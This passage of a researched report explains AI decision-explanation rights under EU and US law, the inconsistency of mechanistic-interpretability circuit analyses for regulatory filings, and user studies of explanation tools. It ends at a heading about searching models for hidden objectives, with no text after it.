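It is harder to say when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists what was postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind: the rules that classify them as high-risk, the requirements for them, and the obligations of the companies that provide and use them. These are all in Chapter III of the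 Act, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from the original date.

On this reading Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that the right covers no systems until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 itself refers to the Act's list of uses, which is already published. The applicant's argument seems stronger, but a court might not accept it. A claim under the GDPR, like CK's, doesn't depend on how this question is resolved.

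### Four reasons at most

In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to give the specific principal reasons or tell the person how to ask for them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, as Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*. Regulation B gives the details, along with an official commentary on it by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the responsible federal agency.

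The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* officially recommends selection, since it says that giving more than four reasons is not likely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if its relevance to credit is unclear to the applicant (the commentary mentions "age of automobile"). But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant in the example would learn that her length of residence mattered, but not that she needed two more years at her address.

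The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the points an applicant got for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and name the factors on which she fell furthest short. With invented averages, the points might look like this:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
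|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −4.5 | −1 |
| Years at address | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

She falls furthest short on length of residence (by 2.5 points) when compared with people who only just passed, and on income (by 3 points) when compared with all applicants. A lender that gave only the top reason could therefore write "length of residence" or "income", since either method is acceptable under the commentary. Each group of applicants serves as a foil, much as Eva and Paul did, but the lender need not say in the notice which one it used. A lender using the first method wouldn't mention her missed payment, because the people who only just passed had missed more payments on average. Yet without the missed payment her score would have risen to 6, higher than either of the other two changes would have raised it.

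Barocas and colleagues criticise these notices together with counterfactual explanations, because both highlight a few factors and withhold the rest. The American rules at least limit which factors the lender can choose, by setting out what its selection method must achieve. The EU judgment sets no such standard for selection, but it requires an explanation that the applicant can understand and use.

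In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. When it announced the second, the CFPB said that a lender had to give specific reasons even if it used a black-box model that made them hard to identify. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the agency's sample form was enough only if the reason was specific and was the principal one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the commentary still requires the actual reasons and makes no exception for complicated models.

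The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) does not list the notices among the main changes, but it does report that Regulation B no longer treats a neutral rule as discriminatory merely because it has worse effects on one group. An applicant who learns from her notice that her length of residence counted against her, and who can show that this factor mostly disadvantages people of her national origin, therefore has weaker grounds for a complaint than she would have had a year earlier.

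Colorado will give applicants something closer to the first item on the Vienna expert's list. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in the state must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The applicant with one missed payment could then find out that the payment was somebody else's. If the data were correct, she would still need to know which of them had made the difference between approval and refusal.

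## Filing a circuit with a regulator: 15,840 analyses of one network

An expert with the credit agency's formula could have checked CK's score by recalculating it. Explaining a neural network's output requires analysing the network, and two analysts may do that differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined how much this would matter if a company submitted a circuit to a regulator. It compared the results of 15,840 different analyses of GPT-2 small, the model that completes the sentence about Mary and John.

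### What the provider has to file

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If the housing association's software counted as high-risk, the software company would be the provider and the association the deployer. The provider must write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market. According to *Article 11*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that carry out some of the official checks) the information they need to assess whether the system complies.

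Point 2(b) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the design specifications, "namely the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and an account of what the system is designed to optimise for. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. Point 3 covers the system's limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable risks such as discrimination.

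Articles 13 and 14 are about the people who work with the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe any technical features that provide information to help explain the output. Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

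None of these provisions mentions circuits. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of the technical evidence, but a provider could probably describe the "general logic" without it. The phrase appears under design specifications, which suggests it refers to what the developers intended, not what the network learned. But for a system built on a language model, the developers' intentions leave out most of what determines whether an applicant gets the flat, and a provider might offer a circuit to explain the rest.

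"General logic" also doesn't specify a foil. A provider who wants to file a circuit first has to choose a behaviour and an alternative to contrast it with, and the Act gives no guidance on either.

No provider has to do this yet, because the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. For systems that are high-risk under Annex I of the Act, the date is 2 August 2028, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 13*.

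In Mahale's view, an audit is worth commissioning only because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. The provider runs the analysis and chooses the settings. If several reasonable settings lead to different findings, the provider can try them all and submit the most convenient finding. A regulator who repeats the analysis with other settings and gets a different answer can't tell whether the provider made a mistake. Mahale borrowed a method from psychology, where some researchers facing the same problem in their own experiments now run every defensible version of an analysis and report how much the results vary.

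### Seven choices

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Researchers now often use programs that score every connection between the network's parts and keep the highest-scoring ones. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at the level of detail Mahale used. Someone who runs such a program has to make these choices, for which he took all the options from published software:

| Choice | Options |
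|---|---|
| Objective for scoring the connections | 7 |
| What replaces an activation that the analyst switches off | 7 |
| Which altered sentences supply the replacement | 4 |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 |
| How well the circuit must perform | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven replacements don't use altered sentences, so the second and third choices together allow 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. That makes 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 analyses. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time, although the software's documentation listed it, which left 15,840 analyses.

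Mahale published his plan and criteria before the main run, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. This makes it less likely that he chose his settings to get a striking result.

In 8,279 of the analyses, no circuit performed well enough to meet the chosen threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

### From a circuit to a statement

An official couldn't interpret a list of connections, so Mahale wrote a fixed rule that turns each circuit into a short statement. He didn't use a language model because its wording might have varied between runs, which would have added another source of disagreement.

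The rule has two versions, each with three levels of detail. For a human overseer, the statement first gives the part of the network where the circuit mainly lies (the early, middle or late layers), then the circuit's size and, at the most detailed level, which parts of the input matter. For an affected person with a right to an explanation under Article 86, it starts with the part of the input that mattered.

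Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers that lead to each statement, then

flip rate = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

The top of the fraction counts the pairs that agree and the bottom counts all pairs. The least detailed statement for an overseer names only the layers, so there are three possible statements. Of the 7,561 analyses, 3,620 pointed to the early layers, 3,299 to the late layers and 642 to the middle layers:

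- agreeing pairs: 3,620 × 3,619 + 3,299 × 3,298 + 642 × 641 ≈ 24.4 million
- all pairs: 7,561 × 7,560 ≈ 57.2 million
- flip rate: 1 − 24.4 / 57.2 ≈ 0.573

So two analysts would disagree about the layers 57.3 per cent of the time. This is close to the worst possible result, about 67 per cent, which would come from an even split between three statements.

### How often the statements disagree

The main result uses the middle level of detail, which adds whether the circuit is "sparse", "moderate" or "distributed". The analyses produced nine different statements, and 73.2 per cent of pairs of analyses disagreed. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5 per cent, was that it was sparse and in the late layers.

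Some of this disagreement would disappear if everyone followed the same standard, so Mahale also calculated the flip rate with some of the differences removed:

| Statement | What the two analyses share | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer, layers and size | nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Overseer, layers and size | performance measure | 59.4% |
| Overseer, layers and size | circuit size | 27.5% |
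| Overseer, layers only | circuit size | 27.1% |
| Affected person, least detailed | nothing in particular | 39.5% |

Of the seven choices, fixing the performance measure reduces disagreement the most, but most pairs still disagree. Fixing any other choice lowers the rate of disagreement by at most about 3 percentage points. Most of the variation in circuit size, however, comes from the replacement activations and altered sentences, and less than 1 per cent comes from the performance measure. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would therefore regulate the choices that make little difference to the statements.

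For the affected person, 72.9 per cent of the analyses supported the more common statement. That figure may look better because only two statements are possible at this level of detail, so an even split would give 50 per cent. Mahale proposes letting a provider file a statement only if at least 80, 90 or 95 per cent of defensible analyses support it, depending on how strict the regulator is. None of the statements he tested reached 80 per cent.

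### Circuits of ten connections and of ten thousand

When only circuits of the same size are compared, the share of pairs that disagree drops to 27 per cent, but this is an average over two very different groups. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, nearly a third of the network. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. Among the smaller ones, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs of the same size disagreed. Neither group is much use to a regulator, and the large circuits perhaps agree only because they include some of everything.

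In a third of the 7,561 analyses, the selected circuit had just 10 connections, and circuits of this size got the right answer in only about 51 per cent of cases. That is close to chance if the task is to rank one name above the other. Such a circuit can still matter to the model, because one of the performance measures captures only how much the model loses without it. But a provider would find it hard to defend as an account of how the system works, and a competent analyst might never have filed it, so the 73.2 per cent figure probably overstates how often two careful analysts would disagree.

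Circuit size may also explain why the two most common statements seem to conflict. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the heads that detect the repeated name are mostly nearer the start of the network, and the heads that copy the other name are near the end. An analyst who kept only the few most influential connections might find the copying, and one who kept thousands would also include the earlier steps. Mahale says the two statements contradict each other. As he words them, they do, because according to them the behaviour happens mainly in different layers, but both analysts could have found real parts of one process.

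The circuits the programs found are not arbitrary. Statements based on them disagreed 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for statements based on randomly chosen sets of connections of the same size.

The study is also limited because it is a preprint by one author and covers only one small model and one task. Mahale lost over half the analyses, and the losses were uneven. One performance measure accounts for 52 per cent of the remaining analyses, when it should have accounted for a quarter. He acknowledges all these limits and has published a plan to replicate the study on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family. He had not run the replication when he wrote the preprint in August 2026, and no result seems to have appeared by early October. Nobody knows whether the flip rate would be higher or lower in a model large enough to sort housing applications.

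### Different circuits, same computation

Even perfect tools might not lead every analyst to the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical rules (such as "exactly one of the two inputs is on"). The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. The group tried both of the usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

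Makou and colleagues looked for the same thing in real language models, using five from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the correct answer was "D". The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture that matched word frequencies in the training text. Three samples for each of these five conditions in each of the five models gave 75 circuits.

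The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But the connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core that most of the bands shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A researcher could easily have mistaken the differences for evidence that the model copies rare words in a special way.

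The likely reason is that networks contain redundant connections. The circuit-finding program tests one connection after another and removes it if the output hardly changes. If either of two connections can do a job, the program can remove the first one it tests, but then it has to keep the second. A slight change in the input can change which one it removes, so another analyst may get a different circuit for the same computation.

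To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They had confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model in six of these models, and the same tests detected the difference.

If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, his flip rate would measure only differences in wording. He checked whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, but circuits with similar accuracy would agree nearly that often by chance. Their agreement scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

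This is good evidence that Mahale's circuits differ in what they do, but weaker evidence that the network has no stable mechanism. Makou and colleagues avoided the kind of scoring method he used because it rates each connection separately and can select connections that don't join up. On the larger Pythia models, one such method recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while theirs recovered 79 to 99 per cent with circuits of the same size. But a version of the lower-scoring method has the best average score on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, so an auditor who used it would be following accepted practice, even if it produced a poor circuit.

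*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) is more encouraging. It followed circuits in Pythia models of several sizes during training, including one for the "Mary" task. According to Makou and colleagues, individual parts appeared and disappeared while the algorithm stayed the same. If that holds more widely, a provider should describe the algorithm ("the model finds the repeated name and writes the other one") rather than its location, which an official probably does not need anyway. However, the programs in Mahale's study return only connections, so somebody still has to work out what the connections do.

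### Error or a different question?

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used other methods to remeasure the faithfulness of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. (This is Joseph Miller, not the Miller who reviewed the research on explanation.) The original score was 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Depending on the method, the new scores ranged from below 0 per cent, meaning the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, to above 100 per cent, meaning it separates the names more strongly than the whole model does.

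Some of the differences come from choices that few readers would notice, such as whether to average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. The spread across sentences was also wide, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it badly on many individual sentences, which would matter to the housing applicant, who has sent in only one letter.

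Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect of this kind. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its parts, including those the program didn't select. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A provider could report the higher figure without saying anything false.

Other choices change the question that the analysis answers. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a short program, so they knew that it computed the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about the position of each letter, which is the same for every input of the same length. If an analyst replaces its activation with one from another input, nothing changes, so the connection is left out of the circuit. Replacing the activation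 with zeros destroys the information, so the analyst has to include the connection. Both circuits are correct, but the first explains only why the network gave this output rather than the one it gives for other letters, while the second also includes what the network needs for any input.

The same applies to "Mary". Miller and colleagues recommend zeros to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, and averages to those who want to know only how it picks the right name. Zeros correspond to the foil "the" and averages to the foil "John", but the analyst now chooses between them through a setting in a program, perhaps without realising it.

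Some of the disagreement in Mahale's study must therefore come from different contrasts. His performance measures include sufficiency, which usually tests what the circuit can do alone, and comprehensiveness, which usually tests what the model loses without it. These can give very different results. The name-mover heads do the copying, but removing them barely reduces the model's performance because backup heads take over. Two analysts who use different measures may disagree because they have answered different questions, and fixing the measure reduced the flip rate more than fixing anything else.

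That can't be the whole explanation, since 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagree when the measure is the same. The random sample of prompts doesn't change the question, so any disagreement it causes is noise. Fixing the sample lowered the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. To find out how much of the disagreement is error, someone would have to fix everything that defines the question at once (the measure, the replacement activations and the altered sentences) and require circuits that can do the task. If analysts still disagreed about the layers, either at least one of them would be wrong, or the network would have several routes and "which layers?" would be a bad question.

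An applicant's expert and a provider's expert could be in this position in court without either having made a mistake. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same mechanism in contradictory ways. A third study then showed that both were partly right and that their different methods prevented a direct comparison.

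### What a standard would have to settle

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop auditing guidelines on a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticism at any time. For example, researchers would run the method on a random baseline, try several sets of altered prompts and report how the results vary, and test on cases they didn't pick. Lan and colleagues point to biology, where a common standard lists what a study of gene activity must report so that others can interpret and repeat it. They also warn that an unsound study can pass a checklist, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tried it out.

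Under Mahale's more specific proposal, the provider would list every choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, publish the rule that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the analyses support the statement it files. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which settings are right. This is practical, but it leaves the provider to draw up the list, and a shorter list will usually produce more agreement. The proposal also counts two correct answers to different questions as a disagreement. Both problems would be smaller if the provider first had to state its contrast.

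Such rules could in principle become part of the technical standards that support the AI Act, but those standards are late. The Council of the EU mentions the delay in the opening recitals of the regulation that amended the Act.

A regulator may also want to know that a system does *not* do something. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent as a central challenge for regulation, largely unsolved even for models that anyone can download and inspect. Having several valid circuits makes this harder. Suppose the software company files a circuit for "refuse" with no connection that carries the applicant's postcode. If another circuit works just as well and includes one, the filing doesn't show that the model ignores postcodes. The company could instead change only the postcode in a thousand letters and count how many decisions change. That test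 has a clear contrast, and two analysts would get nearly the same count from the same letters. Annex IV also already requires providers to document how they tested for potentially discriminatory impacts.

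## Giving non-experts the researchers' tools: an experiment with 61 people

In the cases so far, specialists analysed the network and everyone else received at most a result. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens so that people with no training in AI could run activation patching themselves, in a web browser, on models as large as the ones researchers study. They then tested it with 61 members of the public. They say that almost all earlier evidence about how users read interpretability results comes from other methods, such as saliency maps.

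### Dragging a cell from one sentence to another

PatchLens displays a sentence as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell represents one activation and shows the word closest to it. PatchLens finds this word with the logit lens, a technique that takes the network's last step, which converts activations into word scores, and applies it to an earlier layer. The result approximates what the network would output if it stopped at that layer.

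The user runs two sentences, such as the unfinished ones about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum used earlier to illustrate patching, and drags a cell from one grid onto the same layer of the other. A third grid then shows the run with the replaced activation. In the group's main example, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 lists "France" first and "Paris" only third. When the user drops it on the last piece of "Colosseum", the answer still changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Reading a cell shows only what the activation resembles, so the user has to drag the cell to find out whether the answer depends on that activation.

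The user chooses the contrast by choosing the two sentences, so PatchLens can help someone who knows how to set up the pair answer "why 'Rome' rather than 'Paris'?" The result holds for one place in the network and one pair of sentences. A researcher would try every layer and position, and many pairs.

### What the philosophy students found

Before designing PatchLens, the group held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used the logit lens through a programming notebook and then explored a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, prompted the model with "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

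This is a nice observation, but the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Firm conclusions would have required testing the same list with other occupations, reversing the sexes, and counting the results. The students had little trouble writing single prompts but struggled to design experiments. One produced so many variants that they had too many graphs to look at. Another wanted to study rhyme, and at first got a more common word that didn't rhyme.

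Several students declined to give an opinion of the technique, or said they trusted it because of their conversations with the facilitators rather than its output. A newcomer cannot tell how far to trust a grid of words. Some students also left less sure that they could explain how a language model writes text. The researchers regard this as a healthy correction, since these students had been the most confident at the start and were making competent observations.

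### Thirteen questions about language models

For the main experiment, the group recruited adults online with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a widely used teaching tool. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in the browser and displays its architecture, including the attention heads, and its next-word probabilities. Users can change the text but not the activations. Transformer Explainer was a demanding comparison because, in an earlier study, its users had answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read blog posts or watched videos.

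Afterwards everyone took a multiple-choice test. One question was what a chatbot without memory features takes as input at the start of a new conversation. Another was what it means when a model writes that it is 99 per cent sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
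| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mental demand, 0 to 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |

The PatchLens group got 1.22 fewer answers right on average than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The two tools may therefore teach about equally well, or Transformer Explainer may teach clearly better, but PatchLens is unlikely to be much better on this test. The gap shrank to 0.54 when the researchers put back six people they had excluded, mostly for giving inconsistent answers about their AI background. One question used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial didn't cover, and without that question the gap was 0.91 out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI to begin with. Since nobody took the test beforehand, the scores don't show how much anyone learned from either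 tool.

The difference in prompts is much clearer. PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one and otherwise nearly always added words to the sentence already on the screen. Both tools accept any text, but the PatchLens tutorial supplied 18 example prompts and suggested in every unit that users try one of their own, so the difference probably reflects the tutorial more than patching. Users mostly kept the form of an example and changed the content. For example, after a unit showing that the model has only the information in the prompt, one person tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday".

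PatchLens users also reported less mental demand. Ten of the 32 gave a rating below 7, compared with two of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. When asked what had confused them, about a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, against a tenth of the other group. Transformer Explainer users complained about jargon far more often (45 per cent, against 9). Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lay in the interface and not in the material. That seems a little generous to PatchLens, because not knowing what a layer is counts as a problem with the material, and 38 per cent of PatchLens users had trouble understanding what the rows, layers and cells meant, compared with 24 per cent of Transformer Explainer users who had such trouble.

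One user spent a lot of time dragging cells and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work". This person may not have worked out the controls, or the patch may not have changed the answer. A researcher would count an unchanged answer as a result, since it suggests that the relevant information is somewhere else, but a beginner can't tell it from a fault in the tool.

### General knowledge or an answer

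The test measured what people knew about language models in general. It had no questions about why a model had given a particular answer, so the experiment can't show whether PatchLens helps people find that out.

The experiment came closest to testing contrastive explanation when it had participants rate, before and after using their tool, whether they could explain why a model "produced a particular response rather than a different one", which is almost the exact wording of a contrastive question. More PatchLens users than Transformer Explainer users moved towards agreement, but chance could easily have produced the difference. The ratings also measured only confidence, because nobody had to give such an explanation. On the general questions, PatchLens users had rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group but answered fewer questions correctly.

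Suppose a refused housing applicant had PatchLens and access to the association's model. The tool suits her case partly because the decision is a single word. But her 500-word letter would fill at least 500 rows, and she would need a second, slightly different letter that led to "approve". That letter would already give her a good counterfactual explanation, and the only thing dragging cells would also show her is where in the network the difference had its effect.

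General knowledge can still help an end user decide when to rely on a chatbot. One of the 13 questions asked what a model's explanation of its own answer is, and the correct option was that the model generates it like any other text. Anyone who understands this is less likely to mistake Claude's account of carrying the 1 for a record of its calculation. But evidence on whether such knowledge changes behaviour is mixed. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru in which a short lesson on how a model works did not stop people following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. In another study they cite, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses.

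### Explaining against the answer people would have given

Other researchers have started from the user's foil instead of the network. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, takes little exercise, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests Pilates. An ordinary ("unilateral") explanation lists the points in favour of Pilates, which are its low intensity, its benefits for muscle and flexibility, and its group setting. A contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

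To find the foil, the researchers trained a simple model on the choices of people who had worked without help. They then scored both exercises on each factor and subtracted:

difference = weight × fit of the AI's choice − weight × fit of the likely human choice

The weights came from an expert's rankings. With invented points, Natalie's case might look like this:

| Factor | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
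|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Muscle | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Indoors, in a group | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The explanation includes only the factors where the difference isn't zero. Subtracting the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" similarly cancels out whatever raises both names equally. But the exercise formula is a plain sum, so nobody has to search for its parts.

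Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with one kind of support, and five more alone. The researchers adjusted the final scores for how well each person had done at the start. The simulated AI was right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the researchers could also measure how often people followed it when it was wrong.

| Support during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed wrong suggestions |
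|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People who saw a contrast with the predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than those who saw unilateral explanations. The difference of eight percentage points was modest, less than half a question out of five, but it came from a change in wording and emphasis alone. The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise suited the character in some respects, and that their model predicted an average person's choice although individual choices varied a lot.

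Surprisingly, using people's actual choices as the foil did not work better than predicting those choices. One possible reason is that people had to commit to a choice first and then read why the AI's was better. They felt less competent and less free in this version than when they saw the contrast before deciding. A company that asked users for their foil might therefore annoy them without teaching them more. Guessing the foil is also risky, and *Why Someone Asked "Why" (2026)* notes that earlier work had not examined how well language models match people at inferring an unstated foil.

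No form of contrast significantly reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed (last column of the table). This is discouraging for an end user who wants to know when to distrust an answer. The researchers suspect the reason is that the foil was an even worse choice whenever the AI was wrong, which made the bad suggestion look good by comparison.

The participants learned about exercise rather than the AI. No neural network produced the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a contrast drawn from inside a network would have the same effect. Buçinca and colleagues expect their method to help most when there are many options. When the only options are "refuse" and "approve", the applicant's foil is obvious, so predicting it would help little.

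### How much to include

The contrastive explanations of exercise were also shorter than the unilateral ones, but this probably doesn't account for their success. The version with a random exercise was just as selective, yet people who saw it scored only two points higher afterwards than those who read the full list. Leaving things out seems to help mainly when the foil determines what to leave out.

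In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied how complete an explanation should be, with users of a music recommender. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe two later findings that partly conflict with the idea that people want only one or two causes. In one study, people judging counterfactual explanations seemed to prefer those that changed three or four features. In another, as researchers made a system's rules more complex, people took longer and found the task harder, but their accuracy hardly fell. All of these explanations were far smaller than a 26-head circuit.

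### Liking an explanation and predicting better

Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment with 127 people and an imaginary app for checking whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's decision in 40 new cases without help.

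| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, by fewer than four cases in 80, but not significantly more accurate than the causal group. Yet it was much more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app much more. Asking people for their opinions of the two kinds of explanation would therefore have shown a large difference, most of which was not matched by a difference in how well they could predict the app.

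The counterfactual sentences also contain more information. A reader can't tell from "Because he drank 4 units" where the limit is, whereas the counterfactual shows that for John it lies between 3 and 4. That makes it more striking that the counterfactuals helped so little. A single case covers only one combination of weight, sex and drinking time, and the reader has to work out the rest.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) used the same app and added an unfamiliar one, which followed the same rules but indicated whether a chemical was safe to handle. In their first experiment, 177 people again rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful but predicted the apps' decisions no better. In the second, 173 people had to decide for themselves whether to drive or handle the chemical. This time those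 who had read counterfactual explanations did better, even though they rated them only slightly higher.

In this second result, counterfactual explanations helped when the person in the example had been under the limit, and causal ones helped when the person had been over it. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works better if it names the bad outcome. If this carried over to refusals, "we refused you because your letter did not mention your income" might guide an applicant's next attempt better than "we would have approved you if it had". Nobody has shown that it does, and a driver judging a risk is in a rather different position from someone reapplying.

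In two further experiments, the apps' answers and explanations were wrong in every case. People found these explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice that something was wrong. Most applicants know about as little about how a language model ranks letters as these participants knew about chemical safety ratings, so they would probably also fail to notice a false explanation.

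Companies have a reason to prefer explanations that people like. Finance professionals interviewed by Evite and colleagues treated ease of understanding as a precondition for adopting an AI tool. Some recent studies also report mainly which explanations people like. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations (2026)*, a study of software that detects fake reviews, people rated explanations in ordinary language above highlighted words on all six scales, mostly by a wide margin. These ratings don't show whether the explanations made anyone better at spotting fake reviews.

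Outcomes other than prediction are also worth measuring. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents (2026)*, about software that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars. In that experiment, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they did make people significantly better at saying who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That may be the more useful skill for someone who wants to contest a decision.

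The explanations end users see most often are the chatbot's own. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)* asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

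## Searching a model for a hidden objective: what safety researchers need to know

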